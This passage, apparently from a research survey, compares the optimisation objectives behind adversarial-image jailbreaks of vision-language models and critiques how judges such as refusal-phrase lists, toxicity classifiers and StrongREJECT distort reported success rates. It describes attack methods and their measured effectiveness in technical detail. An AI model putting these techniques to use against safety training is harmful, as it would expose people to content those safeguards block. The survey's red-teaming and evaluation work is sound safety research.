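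Sampling accounts for much of this success. Without any attack, sampling 50 replies from Llama 3.1 broke 46% of requests. After five steps of optimisation, the agreeing target also reached 46%, while the entropy objective reached 64%.

None of these tests used images. Images can control a model's wording precisely, so an image could probably flatten the first-token probabilities easily. But a flat distribution over a large vocabulary might produce nonsense. Applying the objective to more than the first token sometimes made the text models incoherent.

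### Scoring the model's own replies

An attacker can also optimise a judge's score for the model's own replies, with the reinforcement-learning estimator that Geisler and colleagues use on text models. If $R(y)$ is the score for a reply $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the replies the model would produce, the estimator rests on this identity:

$$\nabla_v\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_v \log p(y \mid v, x)\bigr]$$

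The right-hand side needs only the score and the gradient of an ordinary log-probability. In effect, each sampled reply becomes a temporary target, with a weight that depends on its score.

Geisler and colleagues weight each sampled reply by its score minus the average score of the other samples. If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the harmful reply gets a weight of 1 and the others get −1/3 each, so the optimiser moves towards the first and away from the rest. If all four score 0, every weight is zero and the optimiser has no direction to move in, so the method includes a small correction that pushes it away from all of them.

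In their text-only tests, using this objective instead of an agreeing opening raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B. The same judge guided the attack and counted the successes, so the optimiser may have exploited some of the judge's errors. With a different optimiser and a separate judge to guide it, the gains were smaller, from 57% to 69% and from 17% to 22%.

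Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, compared scoring methods more directly, again using only text. Their attack searches for rewordings of a harmful request without access to the target model's weights. They trained a small model to rate how harmful a reply is from 0 to 1, using the average of the ratings that three larger models gave to each of 29,744 replies. They then ran the same search with four scores on 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

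| Score guiding the search | Success by HarmBench's judge | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 1% | 0.06 |
| Words shared by request and reply | 2% | 0.10 |
| Probability of "Sure, here is" | 8% | 0.25 |
| Rated harmfulness of the reply | 59% | 0.79 |

This is strong evidence that the harmfulness rating was the more useful score for this search. It is weaker evidence about objectives for images, because small rewordings can't force the model to start its answer by agreeing, the way optimised pixels can.

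The experiment also uses the harmfulness rating both to steer the search and to pick the final prompt from up to 1,000 that the model has already answered. When "Sure, here is" guides the search, the final prompt has to be chosen without considering the answers, so part of the gap could come from better final selection. Wu and colleagues could have separated the two effects by using "Sure, here is" to guide the search and the harmfulness rating to choose the final prompt.

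Geisler and colleagues tested this more directly. At each step, their text attack proposes many changes and keeps the best one. The attack worked well when they used the gradient of the ordinary agreeing loss to propose changes, as long as they used the judge-based objective to select among them. Even random proposals with judge-based selection beat the standard attack by a wide margin. For text, much of the benefit comes from selecting candidates by the replies they produce, and the same may be true of Hao and colleagues' saved images.

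### Noise, cost and the judge's mistakes

A score based on replies is closer to what people mean by harm, but it gives the optimiser much less guidance early in an attack. If an image produces a harmful reply 1% of the time and the optimiser samples four replies per step, 96% of steps will produce no harmful reply. Geisler and colleagues found that their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they also scored shorter portions of each reply to get more guidance. Adding one random reply to the standard target brought no clear benefit on Llama-3-8B. The large gains came from also including the most likely harmful reply found so far and the model's current greedy reply.

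Generating replies to score also takes time. *ECHO* used an average of 877 queries per request, but it was still faster than Zou and colleagues' attack, which must compute gradients and test many candidate suffixes. *ECHO* took 82 seconds per request, compared with 126 for that attack. Sending that many queries to a commercial service, however, would be expensive and easy to notice.

An alternative is to replace the discrete choice of words with a smooth approximation, so that gradients can pass through both the model and the judge. However, an attack that succeeds on the approximation may fail on the real model, as Rando and colleagues' experience with image rounding shows.

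Optimising against a judge also exploits the judge's errors. Rando and colleagues had to exclude replies full of special characters from their successes on one defended model. An attack optimised for a judge that accepts such text could end up producing gibberish. *ECHO*'s rating model is given only the reply, so it can't check whether the reply answers the request. But *ECHO*'s results held up when two people rated 200 of its replies without seeing the automatic scores. They counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successes, compared with 71% for HarmBench's judge.

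A judge's small error rate matters more when many replies are sampled. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that it will label at least one of 50 harmless replies as harmful. Beyer and colleagues used a judge designed to produce few false positives and checked a subset of its decisions against human labels. These precautions are especially important when one harmful reply in 50 is enough for an attack to count as a success.

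### Image generators instead of pixels

Most image attacks that score replies train a model to create pictures instead of adjusting pixels directly. *RedDiffuser* (Wang and Ma, 2025) fine-tuned an image generator so that its pictures led LLaVA to continue partly toxic sentences in a toxic way. The reward was the average of Detoxify's six toxicity scores for the continuation, plus a term that kept the picture faithful to its description. The rate of unsafe responses rose by up to 10.7 points on the original sentences and 8.9 points on new ones. It rose by 26.8 points when the pictures were transferred to a Llama vision model.

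*STARE* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a similar toxicity reward and trains both the image generator and an editor of its prompts. It notes that a single final score gives little information about which stage of image generation mattered. Both studies reward toxic continuations, but these continuations may reflect a hostile tone rather than weaker refusals.

Other methods have a judge score the whole answer. *VERA-V* (2025) trains an attacker model to write paired text and image prompts, using a judge's estimate of whether the VLM's reply is a successful jailbreak. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) also trains an attacker on judged replies, comparing each score with others for the same request. Both attackers control the text as well as the image, so a successful jailbreak doesn't show how much the image contributed.

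Work on existing images is closer to the pixel attacks. *PBI-Attack* (2024) alternately chooses an image component and a text suffix to maximise the toxicity of the output. Zhao and colleagues' query-based method adjusted pixels according to the model's replies, but it rewarded similarity to a chosen description rather than harm. *Zer0-Jack* (2024) estimates pixel gradients from queries alone, and this technique could in principle work with a judge's score.

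Fixed targets remain common in direct pixel attacks. *JaiLIP* (2025), for instance, combines a loss on a chosen set of harmful sentences with a penalty for changing the original picture. None of the image studies discussed here keeps the request fixed and uses gradients to optimise pixels for how harmful a judge rates the model's own replies. An experiment that would need less compute could save images from an ordinary run, choose one by its loss and another by how harmful a judge rates the replies, and compare them on new requests with a different judge.

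## Which targets give general compliance, and which give memorised text?

An image can reach a low loss by making the model comply with harmful requests, or by making it write the target text, or a close imitation of it, whatever the user asks. Four tests help distinguish these two kinds of image, and few papers use all four.

### Four tests for a finished image

The most common test tries the image on requests that were not used to optimise it. This shows which images work mainly on the requests they were optimised for, as the single-request images of Rando and colleagues did.

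A stricter version uses subjects that the training text didn't cover. If the targets all concern computer crime, the researcher asks about fraud or violence. An image that weakens refusals in general should still work on those subjects.

The researcher can also measure how much the output overlaps with the target. For a corpus objective, the researcher can compute the loss on similar sentences that the optimiser never saw. These sentences should become more likely if the image has made the model hateful in general, but will have almost no probability if the image has only memorised its targets. With a prefix objective, the opening is supposed to match the target, so only the text after it counts.

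The last test is usefulness. A judge sees the request and the reply together and decides whether the reply does what the user wanted.

No single test is enough. An image might make the model agree, restate the request and stop. It would pass tests on new requests and new subjects if nobody checked for an answer, and the output would never copy a whole training target because each restatement is different. Only the usefulness test would catch this. But a recited insult and a polite refusal both score zero for usefulness, so the researcher also has to check the output's overlap with the training targets to tell them apart.

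### Three sets of targets

Schaeffer and colleagues varied the target text more widely than any other image study discussed here. They used three sets of harmful requests and paired each request with its own target reply.

| Set | Target replies | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | "Sure", then the request restated | 416 | 104 |
| Edited conversations | Harmful replies adapted by hand from people's attempts to provoke a chatbot | 416 | 104 |
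| Generated | Detailed answers on 51 harmful subjects | 48,000 | 12,000 |

AdvBench's targets stop before any answer begins, so this set amounts to a prefix objective. The generated set is at the opposite extreme, with full answers as targets. For each of the 51 subjects, Claude 3 Opus listed 100 subtopics and wrote 20 requests on each, for a total of 102,000. Llama 3 8B wrote 20 answers to every request, and Claude picked the most harmful one. The researchers kept a pair only if Claude then gave the answer its top harmfulness rating, and they removed warnings from the answers by hand. About 60,000 pairs remained.

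In an experiment on 30 VLMs, images optimised against one model at a time all jailbroke their own model within 500 optimisation steps. Safety training of the underlying language model made no clear difference to the speed. Images optimised against groups of eight models worked on all eight, including on held-out requests. They took about as many steps as an image for one model and reached the same loss.

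The usefulness test was reasonably strict. Claude 3 Opus rated replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and helpful to the user), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100%. One attacked model scored 87.5%, which means its replies averaged 4.5 out of 5, not that 87.5% of requests succeeded.

None of the three target sets produced an image that transferred from a single model to an unrelated one. The published results for groups of eight unrelated models use AdvBench targets, so they don't show whether using detailed answers as targets would have helped.

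Similarity between models affected transfer far more than the target did. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data lost most of its effect as the model trained further. Its score fell from 87.5% on the original to about 40% after three passes, compared with roughly 30% for an ordinary image. Optimising against eight close relatives of a model brought the score on that model close to the maximum. However, no image transferred to one relative, whose developers had trained the connecting layer alone before training it together with the language model. This suggests that transfer depends on how a model feeds image vectors into its language model.

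Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the optimiser too much freedom. There are nearly 10^1,900,000 possible 512 by 512 pixel images, so optimising against eight models and thousands of target answers may still produce an image that works only on those models. UltraBreak's results fit this idea, since removing its constraints on the image reduced transfer more than replacing its loss did.

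### Why new AdvBench requests are an easy test

Every target reply in AdvBench says "Sure" and restates the request, so an image that gets the model to do this will lower the loss on the 104 test pairs about as much as on the 416 training pairs. The held-out loss can't show whether the model would then answer the request. Claude's ratings can, but they don't fix the similarity among AdvBench's requests. Nearly all are commands, and most ask for dangerous or illegal help.

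The generated set is far more varied, but its test may also be easier than its size suggests. If the researchers split the pairs at random, most subtopics in the test set also appeared in training. They don't report training an image on one of the three sets and testing it on requests from another.

When Wang and colleagues switched from AdvBench to the 40 instructions of Qi and colleagues, their ranking of targets reversed. They made their MiniGPT-4 images from 66 AdvBench requests, the 66 hateful sentences of Qi and colleagues, or both. The column for the 40 instructions combines the four published categories, weighted by the likely number of instructions in each.

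| Attack on MiniGPT-4 | Training requests | New AdvBench requests | The 40 instructions | "Hostility to humanity" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 37% | 46% | 33% |
| Image, hateful sentences | Does not apply | 64% | 82% | 60% |
| Image, agreeing openings | 89% | 83% | 68% | 7% |
| Image from both, plus a text suffix | 100% | 96% | 91% | 47% |

The image with agreeing openings hardly overfitted by the usual held-out test, losing only six points between training requests and new ones. But its advantage over no attack fell from 46 points on AdvBench to 22 on the 40 instructions, and in the "hostility to humanity" category it did worse than no attack. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the instructions in this category are questions, whereas the training requests were commands. The image's effect may therefore depend partly on how a request is phrased. The evidence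 is thin because the category has only three instructions and 15 responses, with one success for the image and five for no attack.

The image trained on hateful sentences had no requests in its training data, so it couldn't overfit to their form. It gained 27 points on AdvBench and 36 on the 40 instructions.

### Hateful text first, agreement second

Each target had a typical failure. When asked for a message encouraging self-harm, the model shown the image optimised on agreeing openings agreed, then wrote a message urging the reader to seek help. The image optimised on hateful sentences made the model rant instead of following instructions. Wang and colleagues hoped to fix both problems by optimising an image first on the hateful sentences, with no request in the context, and then on agreeing openings.

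The reported 96% success rate for this method is for the image used with a text suffix, and the second stage optimises the two together. Without the hateful stage, the image and suffix reached 92%, so that stage added only four points, slightly less than it did with an image alone. The hateful stage also gave the image extra optimisation steps, so a fair comparison would give the image that skipped that stage the same number of extra steps on some other text.

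In the combined attack, the second stage seems to overwrite most of the hateful style from the first. When the model continued toxic snippets, Perspective API found identity attacks in 7.3% of continuations with the combined attack's image, compared with 6.4% for the image optimised on agreeing openings alone and 18.1% for the one optimised on hateful sentences alone. If the first stage helps, it may do so by giving the optimiser a better starting point.

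Wang and colleagues also replaced the suffix with a second image, and the model showed clear signs of memorisation. It more often wrote its agreeing sentence twice, or wrote it once and stopped. Success on the 40 instructions fell to about 74%. They suggest that two images optimised for the same opening outweigh the user's request, but add that the model had seldom seen two images at once in training.

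### Agreeing openings before harmful text

Another way to combine the two aims is to put them in one target. Liu and Tang (2025), in *VisualDAN*, attach a randomly chosen agreeing phrase $a_j$ to the front of each harmful target text $y_j$, and keep the matching request $x_j$ in the context:

$$L(v) = -\sum_{j} \log p(a_j \oplus y_j \mid v, x_j)$$

The name refers to "Do Anything Now", a family of hand-written jailbreak prompts. Varying the phrase should make the image less likely to overfit to one sentence, and including the user's request should make the answer more specific to it.

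The best result is on MiniGPT-v2, a 2023 model built on a safety-trained version of Llama 2. Human checkers found that none of Qi and colleagues' 40 instructions succeeded with a blank image, while 92.5% succeeded with an image optimised without any limit on how much it could change. This is better evidence of general compliance than most results on MiniGPT-4, which answers many of the same instructions without any attack. On the five other models, human-checked success ranged from 60% to 92.5%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's no-attack rates for those models come from a search for refusal phrases.

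Success on MiniGPT-v2 also rose as Liu and Tang loosened the limit on pixel changes, from 12.5% with changes of up to 16, to 65% with changes of up to 64, to 92.5% with no limit. But Bailey and colleagues had found that removing the limit made the model repeat its opening and answer less often. The varied phrases or the different models might explain the difference.

In one of the paper's ablations, an image trained on AdvBench without the agreeing phrases did clearly worse on the 40 instructions. AdvBench's replies already start with "Sure", so unless Liu and Tang removed that word, they compared a standard opening with a longer and more varied one.

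A second ablation separates toxicity from usefulness better than any other experiment on image targets. Liu and Tang added increasing numbers of toxic strings to the training text. To measure toxicity, they prompted the model with the 66 hateful sentences and scored its output with Perspective API. GPT-4 judged usefulness, probably on replies to the 40 instructions, since the percentages are consistent with that total. GPT-4 counted a reply as useful only if it addressed the request, was harmful and gave specific advice or explanation.

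| Toxic strings added | Outputs flagged as toxic | Useful harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6% | 60.0% |
| 500 | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 38.5% | 85.0% |
| 2,000 | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| 3,000 | 53.0% | 27.5% |

The last image produced the most toxic output but the least useful, because the model had begun to write toxic sentences unrelated to the request. If every image had the same number of optimisation steps and drew its targets evenly, some of the decline in usefulness may have come from the larger share of toxic strings, which left fewer steps for the pairs that teach the model to answer. Liu and Tang also warn that toxicity varied between images made with the same number of strings, so the exact position of the peak means little.

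On MiniGPT-4, the average success rate across 13 categories of harmful request was 39.8% without an attack, 57.1% with the hateful sentences as targets and 74.9% with the new targets. The hateful image gained least on requests about hate speech, where it raised the success rate from 25.8% to 32.5%. The new targets raised it to 71.8%.

Li and colleagues tested the same hateful sentences as a baseline for their attention losses and also found that they were not especially effective on hate-speech requests. The success rate on these requests was 28.2% on Qwen-VL and 24.5% on LLaVA-1.5, close to the averages of 26.6% and 30.0% over all 13 categories. These results conflict with the large gains on requests for abuse among the 40 instructions, so the wording of a benchmark's requests may matter as much as their subject.

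### Encouragement with no harmful content

Qi and colleagues proposed that hateful sentences work by shifting the model into a "jailbroken mode". If so, harmless sentences should fail. Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025) came close to testing this in *Defense-to-Attack*. The image objective in their method, Defense2Attack, has the same form as the corpus objective and needs no particular request, but its target sentences are encouragements such as "It is completely feasible".

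In the ablation on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with pictures, this image alone did considerably better than no attack, so harmful target text is evidently not essential. The result doesn't rule out a general disturbance of the model's safety training, though, because an encouraging sentence is a kind of agreement. Ruling that out would require an image optimised on neutral text, such as weather reports.

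The full method says less about targets because it also rewrites the request to look like a safety instruction and adds a suffix from a trained generator. The rewriting alone succeeded on more than 60% of requests to open models. Adding the suffix to the rewritten request helped more than adding the image did. On the 40 instructions, the full method beat the hateful image by 77.5% to 57.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and by 65.0% to 42.5% on InstructBLIP, but the hateful image had no help from rewritten text. (The table gives the full method 22.5% on MiniGPT-4, the same as no attack. This contradicts the paper's statement that it won on every model, so the figure may be a misprint.)

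### What happened on Qwen2-VL?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released in 2023. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced UltraBreak, reran two of the older attacks on Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model. All results below are white-box. The first three columns are success rates according to HarmBench's classifier, and the last is the average StrongREJECT score, out of 1.

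| Attack on Qwen2-VL | SafeBench | AdvBench | MM-SafetyBench | Usefulness on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 0.4% | 26.2% | 0.00 |
| Image, corpus objective | 1.0% | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0.00 |
| Wang and colleagues' image and suffix | 97.8% | 70.0% | 54.8% | 0.36 |
| UltraBreak | 81.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% | 0.45 |

The corpus image didn't merely fail. Without it, Qwen2-VL complied with 58 of the 315 SafeBench requests, and with it, only three.

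The paper describes the text used to make that image in two ways. It first states that the researchers followed the original method and used the hateful sentences, then adds that, for fairness, all methods used SafeBench-Tiny, a small set of harmful requests. Both statements can be true if the second refers to the stage of Wang and colleagues' attack that needs requests, since the corpus objective doesn't use any. The description of that attack supports this reading, because the attack starts from the finished hateful image. The 1.0% therefore most likely comes from an image made with the 66 hateful sentences.

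Qwen2-VL may have recited hate instead of answering. The results across models give this some support. In relative terms, success on SafeBench fell most on Qwen2-VL, the model whose output the image was built to control. On Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, success was higher with the image than without it (28.9% compared with 14.3%, and 67.6% compared with 46.0%). However, the image might also have made Qwen2-VL refuse more often or describe the picture. When Li and colleagues showed failures of the corpus image on the older Qwen-VL, one reply was a refusal and another described a panda. Counting the overlap between the 315 replies and the 66 sentences would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't do this.

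Li and colleagues' overall result for Qwen-VL, where the same sentences reached 68.8% on AdvBench, appears to contradict the Qwen2-VL result. But Qwen-VL is a year older, and Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, which Chen and colleagues found would accept harmful text unrelated to the request. Either difference could explain much of the gap. Testing Qwen-VL with a strict judge, or Qwen2-VL with Llama Guard 3, would show which matters more.

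Adding agreement and requests changed the outcome. Wang and colleagues' attack starts from the same hateful image, yet it beat UltraBreak on SafeBench, which supplied the training requests for both. On AdvBench the two were nearly level, because Wang and colleagues' attack fell 28 points and UltraBreak fell nine. UltraBreak's constraints on the image seem to matter at least as much as its target for requests from a new source, just as they do for transfer. A version with the same semantic loss but no constraints fell 27 points, almost as many as Wang and colleagues' attack, while a version with the constraints and ordinary cross-entropy fell 15.

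UltraBreak's answers were also somewhat more useful on average. If failed replies scored close to zero, its successful replies averaged about 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for the older attack.

On other models, the older attack averaged 20.0% on SafeBench, below the 40.6% with no attack. UltraBreak and both older attacks had almost no effect on GPT-5 and lowered success on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

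Researchers still use fixed collections of harmful text. *Jailbreak Connectivity*, from October 2026, removes the user's request during optimisation and targets the whole range of harmful outputs, approximated by 100 sentences from AdvBench. Including more kinds of harm doesn't by itself prevent memorisation, since a model could also learn to produce those 100 sentences.

The direct comparisons between image targets so far cover only a few pairs.

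| Targets compared | Evidence from images |
|---|---|
| Hateful sentences and agreeing openings | Wang and colleagues, on MiniGPT-4 |
| Hateful sentences, with and without toxic words after harmless phrases | Kim and colleagues, on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 |
| Exact words and similar words | The UltraBreak paper, on Qwen2-VL |
| Agreeing openings and detailed answers, tested on the same new requests | None found |
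| A refusal penalty alone and an agreeing opening alone | None found for models that write from left to right |
| A fixed target and a judge's score for the model's own replies | None found |

Even the first three comparisons don't hold everything else equal. Wang and colleagues included requests in the training data for only one of their two images, Kim and colleagues chose the stopping point for one image but not the other, and the UltraBreak comparison uses only one finished image for each loss. We found no study that optimised images for all the main families of objective on one model with the same pixel limits, computation, test requests and judge. None of these comparisons tested attacks on Qwen3-VL or a newer open-weight model.

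The missing comparison between agreeing openings and detailed answers should take the least work, because Schaeffer and colleagues have already optimised images on both kinds of target, against the same models and with the same settings. Testing each image on requests from the other set would require no further optimisation.

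## How does the choice of target distort reported success rates?

Comparing targets requires a judge to decide which replies count as successes, and every judge makes mistakes. These mistakes can favour one objective when the scoring rule rewards the same surface feature as that objective, such as toxic wording or an agreeing first sentence. The optimiser then raises the score whether or not the model helps with the request. Mistakes that affected all objectives equally would matter little, because the better objective would still score higher.

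Suppose a share $s$ of replies really comply. The judge counts a share $t$ of these, and by mistake also counts a share $f$ of the failures. The reported attack success rate is then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} = t\,s + f\,(1 - s)$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for two images, and $t$ is larger than $f$, the image with more real successes always gets the higher score, but the gap between the scores is the real gap multiplied by $t - f$. If one objective produces failures that the judge tends to count as successes, $f$ is higher for that objective, and the order can reverse.

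### Scoring rules that flatter an objective

| Target | Scoring rule that rewards the same feature | A failure that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentences | Toxicity classifier | A rant that ignores the request |
| Agreeing opening | Search for the opening | Agreement followed by nothing |
| Less refusal wording | List of refusal phrases | Nonsense, or an evasion in other words |
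| Vector of a harmful picture | Any mention of the subject | A description of the picture |

A toxicity classifier favours hateful targets because it counts rants as successes and misses dangerous answers in calm language, which other objectives are more likely to produce. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) gives both as reasons not to treat a toxicity score as a measure of success. The effect can be large. On InstructBLIP, Kim and colleagues' image optimised on toxic words led the plain corpus image by 39 points when Perspective API scored the replies, but by only six when Llama Guard did.

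Scoring responses by searching for an agreeing opening creates a different bias. It favors images optimized for a prefix, which count as successes as soon as the model writes the phrase, over images optimized on a corpus, which count as failures if the model gives a useful answer without the phrase.

According to Mu, early jailbreak studies often counted any reply that did not begin with a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. A refusal-suppression objective optimises almost exactly this measure, especially if the attacker and the judge use the same list. A refusal in unlisted wording then lowers the loss and raises the reported success rate.

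Embedding objectives make a model recognise a harmful subject, so a judge that accepts any mention of the subject will count a plain description of the picture as a successful jailbreak. This is a particular risk when the judge doesn't see the request.

### One hundred replies scored four ways

The ranking of two objectives can change, as a hypothetical example shows. A researcher optimises one image with hateful sentences as the target and another with openings that agree to a request, then tests each image on the same 50 harmful requests, which gives 100 replies.

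| Type of reply | Hateful-sentence image | Agreeing-opening image |
|---|---|---|
| Useful answer that starts by agreeing | 2 | 14 |
| Useful answer that starts some other way | 16 | 0 |
| Agreement, then nothing useful | 0 | 30 |
| Hateful rant that ignores the request | 20 | 0 |
| Refusal in a listed phrase | 10 | 4 |
| Evasion without a listed phrase | 2 | 2 |

Four scoring rules give these success rates for the same replies:

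| Scoring rule | Hateful-sentence image | Agreeing-opening image |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic wording | 40% | 0% |
| Agreeing opening | 4% | 88% |
| No listed refusal phrase | 80% | 92% |
| Useful answer to the request | 36% | 28% |

The hateful-sentence image produced more useful answers than the other image, but it scores lower under two of the rules. The refusal list reverses the order because it counts 32 of the other image's 36 failures (89%) as successes, compared with 22 of the hateful-sentence image's 32 (69%). These percentages are the two values of $f$ in the formula.

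The toxicity classifier puts the images in the right order, but only by luck. If five of the hateful-sentence image's useful answers had been rants instead, its toxicity score would have risen to 50% even though its real success rate would have dropped to 26%, below the other image's.

### The dispute over Niu and colleagues' transfer results

Many of these points bear on a disagreement over whether jailbreak images transfer between VLMs. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, reported images that do, but Schaeffer and colleagues later did not find such transfer in larger tests. Niu, Ren and colleagues optimised one image on three versions of MiniGPT-4 at once, using the usual prefix loss on 25 AdvBench requests. They then tested it on four other VLMs from 2023 with 100 new requests.

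Their paper counts a reply as a failure if it refuses or is irrelevant, and divides successes into three types. The first contains harmful content that directly answers the request. The second partly relates to the request and partly describes harmful content in the image. The third repeats or rephrases the request with little information, which Zhu and colleagues would have labelled incomplete.

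| Model shown the image | One image: direct answers | One image: all types | Two images: direct answers | Two images: all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 55% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| LLaVA | 25% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 18% | 41% | 25% | 59% |
| InstructBLIP | 2% | 24% | 6% | 33% |

mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2 have the same reported success rate, 59%, but MiniGPT-v2 gave fewer than half as many direct answers. On InstructBLIP, 27 of the 33 successes were of the two weaker types. The last two columns combine two images from separate runs, and the paper doesn't explain how. If a request counted as a success when either image worked, the attack had two chances at each request in those columns.

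Schaeffer and colleagues raise five objections to Niu and colleagues' work in an appendix. The most damaging is that Niu and colleagues give no success rates without an attack, so a reader can't tell how much the image added. One of the published examples of transfer is a fake news article about a politician, written by LLaVA. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request without an image, it wrote a nearly identical article. They add that LLaVA's overall success rate of about 25% is close to what they see from their own VLMs without an attack.

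This doesn't explain away all four transfer results. The 55% on mPLUG-Owl2 is well above that baseline, although the model might simply comply more often than LLaVA. MiniGPT-v2's own baseline is better known, because Liu and Tang found that it complied with none of Qi and colleagues' 40 instructions when shown a blank image. If it complies as rarely with AdvBench requests, the 18% of direct answers reflects some real transfer. That would only slightly contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' main finding, since MiniGPT-v2 and one of the attacked models come from the same family and both use Llama 2.

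The second objection is that sampling noise could explain many of the differences between conditions in Niu and colleagues' results. Those differences are about five points, while Schaeffer and colleagues see swings of about ten from random sampling alone. Simple statistics support this objection, since with 100 independent requests and a true rate of 25%, two measurements of the same attack will often differ by six points and occasionally by 12. The rise from 24% to 28% on LLaVA, when the attack went from two models and one image to three models and two images, is therefore within sampling noise. The same change raised the rate on MiniGPT-v2 from 34% to 59%, which is too much to be sampling noise, though the second image may account for most of it.

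Schaeffer and colleagues' third objection is to the weaker types of success. They couldn't work out who or what had sorted the replies into types, or find the examples of each type that the paper promises.

The other two objections conflict with what Niu and colleagues wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues say that any reply counted as a success unless it started with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense would count. Niu and colleagues say that irrelevant replies counted as failures. A list of phrases also can't sort replies into three types, so some other method must have produced at least part of the table. Schaeffer and colleagues don't give the basis for their claim, though they say elsewhere that the code behind some papers in the field doesn't match the written description.

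They also say that the images started as harmful pictures, such as a grenade, which would make it easier for a model to mention the subject and score a success. According to the paper, the images in the transfer tests started as plain grey. A separate experiment made small changes to harmful photographs, and its success rate on new requests and photographs never exceeded 38% in any category, so starting from a harmful picture evidently wasn't enough for a high score on those models. But the second type of success, which made up half of InstructBLIP's successes with two images, is hard to explain if the images started as plain grey, because they would contain no harmful content to describe.

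Niu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Testing the four models on the same 100 requests with a plain grey image, and counting only direct answers, would settle most of the dispute.

### What StrongREJECT measures

StrongREJECT is the best-known attempt to score usefulness instead of surface features. Souly, Lu and colleagues built it for text-only models in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), after finding that many published success rates looked inflated. For example, an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4, but when the team tried to reproduce it, most of the outputs were empty or incoherent.

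The name covers both a set of 313 harmful requests and an automatic evaluator. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that agrees but has no specific or convincing content.

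Souly and colleagues compared evaluators' scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies that 17 text jailbreaks produced on four models. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the first column below shows how far each evaluator's average was above or below the human average. The second shows how closely its ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

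| Evaluator | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with instructions to GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Searching for refusal phrases inflated the scores and tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones. The moderation tool's scores look more conservative, mainly because it missed harmful replies. On replies that people rated as at least partly harmful, its scores were off by 0.76 on average.

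A plausible cause of the negative ranking is that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tend to make models less capable, as Souly and colleagues found. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so any change in its answers had to come from a change in ability. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals on other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on harmless exam questions.

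Wang and colleagues suspected a similar problem with images optimised on hateful sentences. The exam test would be easy to repeat with images by showing the model a jailbreak image alongside harmless questions and counting the correct answers. If an objective lowers this score, a refusal list is likely to overstate its success rate.

Souly and colleagues warn that StrongREJECT may not suit models that take images. In attacks like *Jailbreak in pieces*, the text is only a harmless question and doesn't reveal what the attacker wanted, so the researcher has to give a text-only evaluator the full request.

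### Eight hundred human labels

Zhu and colleagues also used their 800 hand-labelled replies to text attacks to check three existing judges and their own. On Gemma-2, the success rate was about 10% according to the hand labels, but the highest rate from an existing judge was nearly 40%. To reach that figure, the judge would have had to misclassify at least about a third of the failures as successes.

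Their appendix suggests a slightly smaller error. It gives the share of replies on which each judge agreed with the labels.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5% | 84.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 94.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

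The HarmBench judge's verdicts differed from the labels on 24% of Gemma-2's replies, so the judge can't have overstated the success rate by more than 24 points. Either the true rate was nearer 15% or the highest estimate was nearer 35%, and the overstatement is large in both cases.

The judges never scored a direct refusal as a success. Their errors came from incomplete and unfaithful replies. Most of Gemma-2's replies were unfaithful, which explains why the judges did worst on it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers built these judges on replies from older models, which usually either refused or complied.

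Lowering the loss on a prefix objective replaces refusals, which judges recognise, with failures that they often miss. The reported success rate can therefore rise during optimisation even if the model gives no more real answers.

StrongREJECT detected only one of these two failures. Its fine-tuned version gave 0.13 to a reply that agreed and then stopped, but 0.93 to the reply that answered a question about planting a bomb with gardening advice, which was specific and fluent but useless to an attacker. StrongREJECT also had a small advantage in the comparison, because Zhu and colleagues chose the success cut-off that worked best for it on these same labels.

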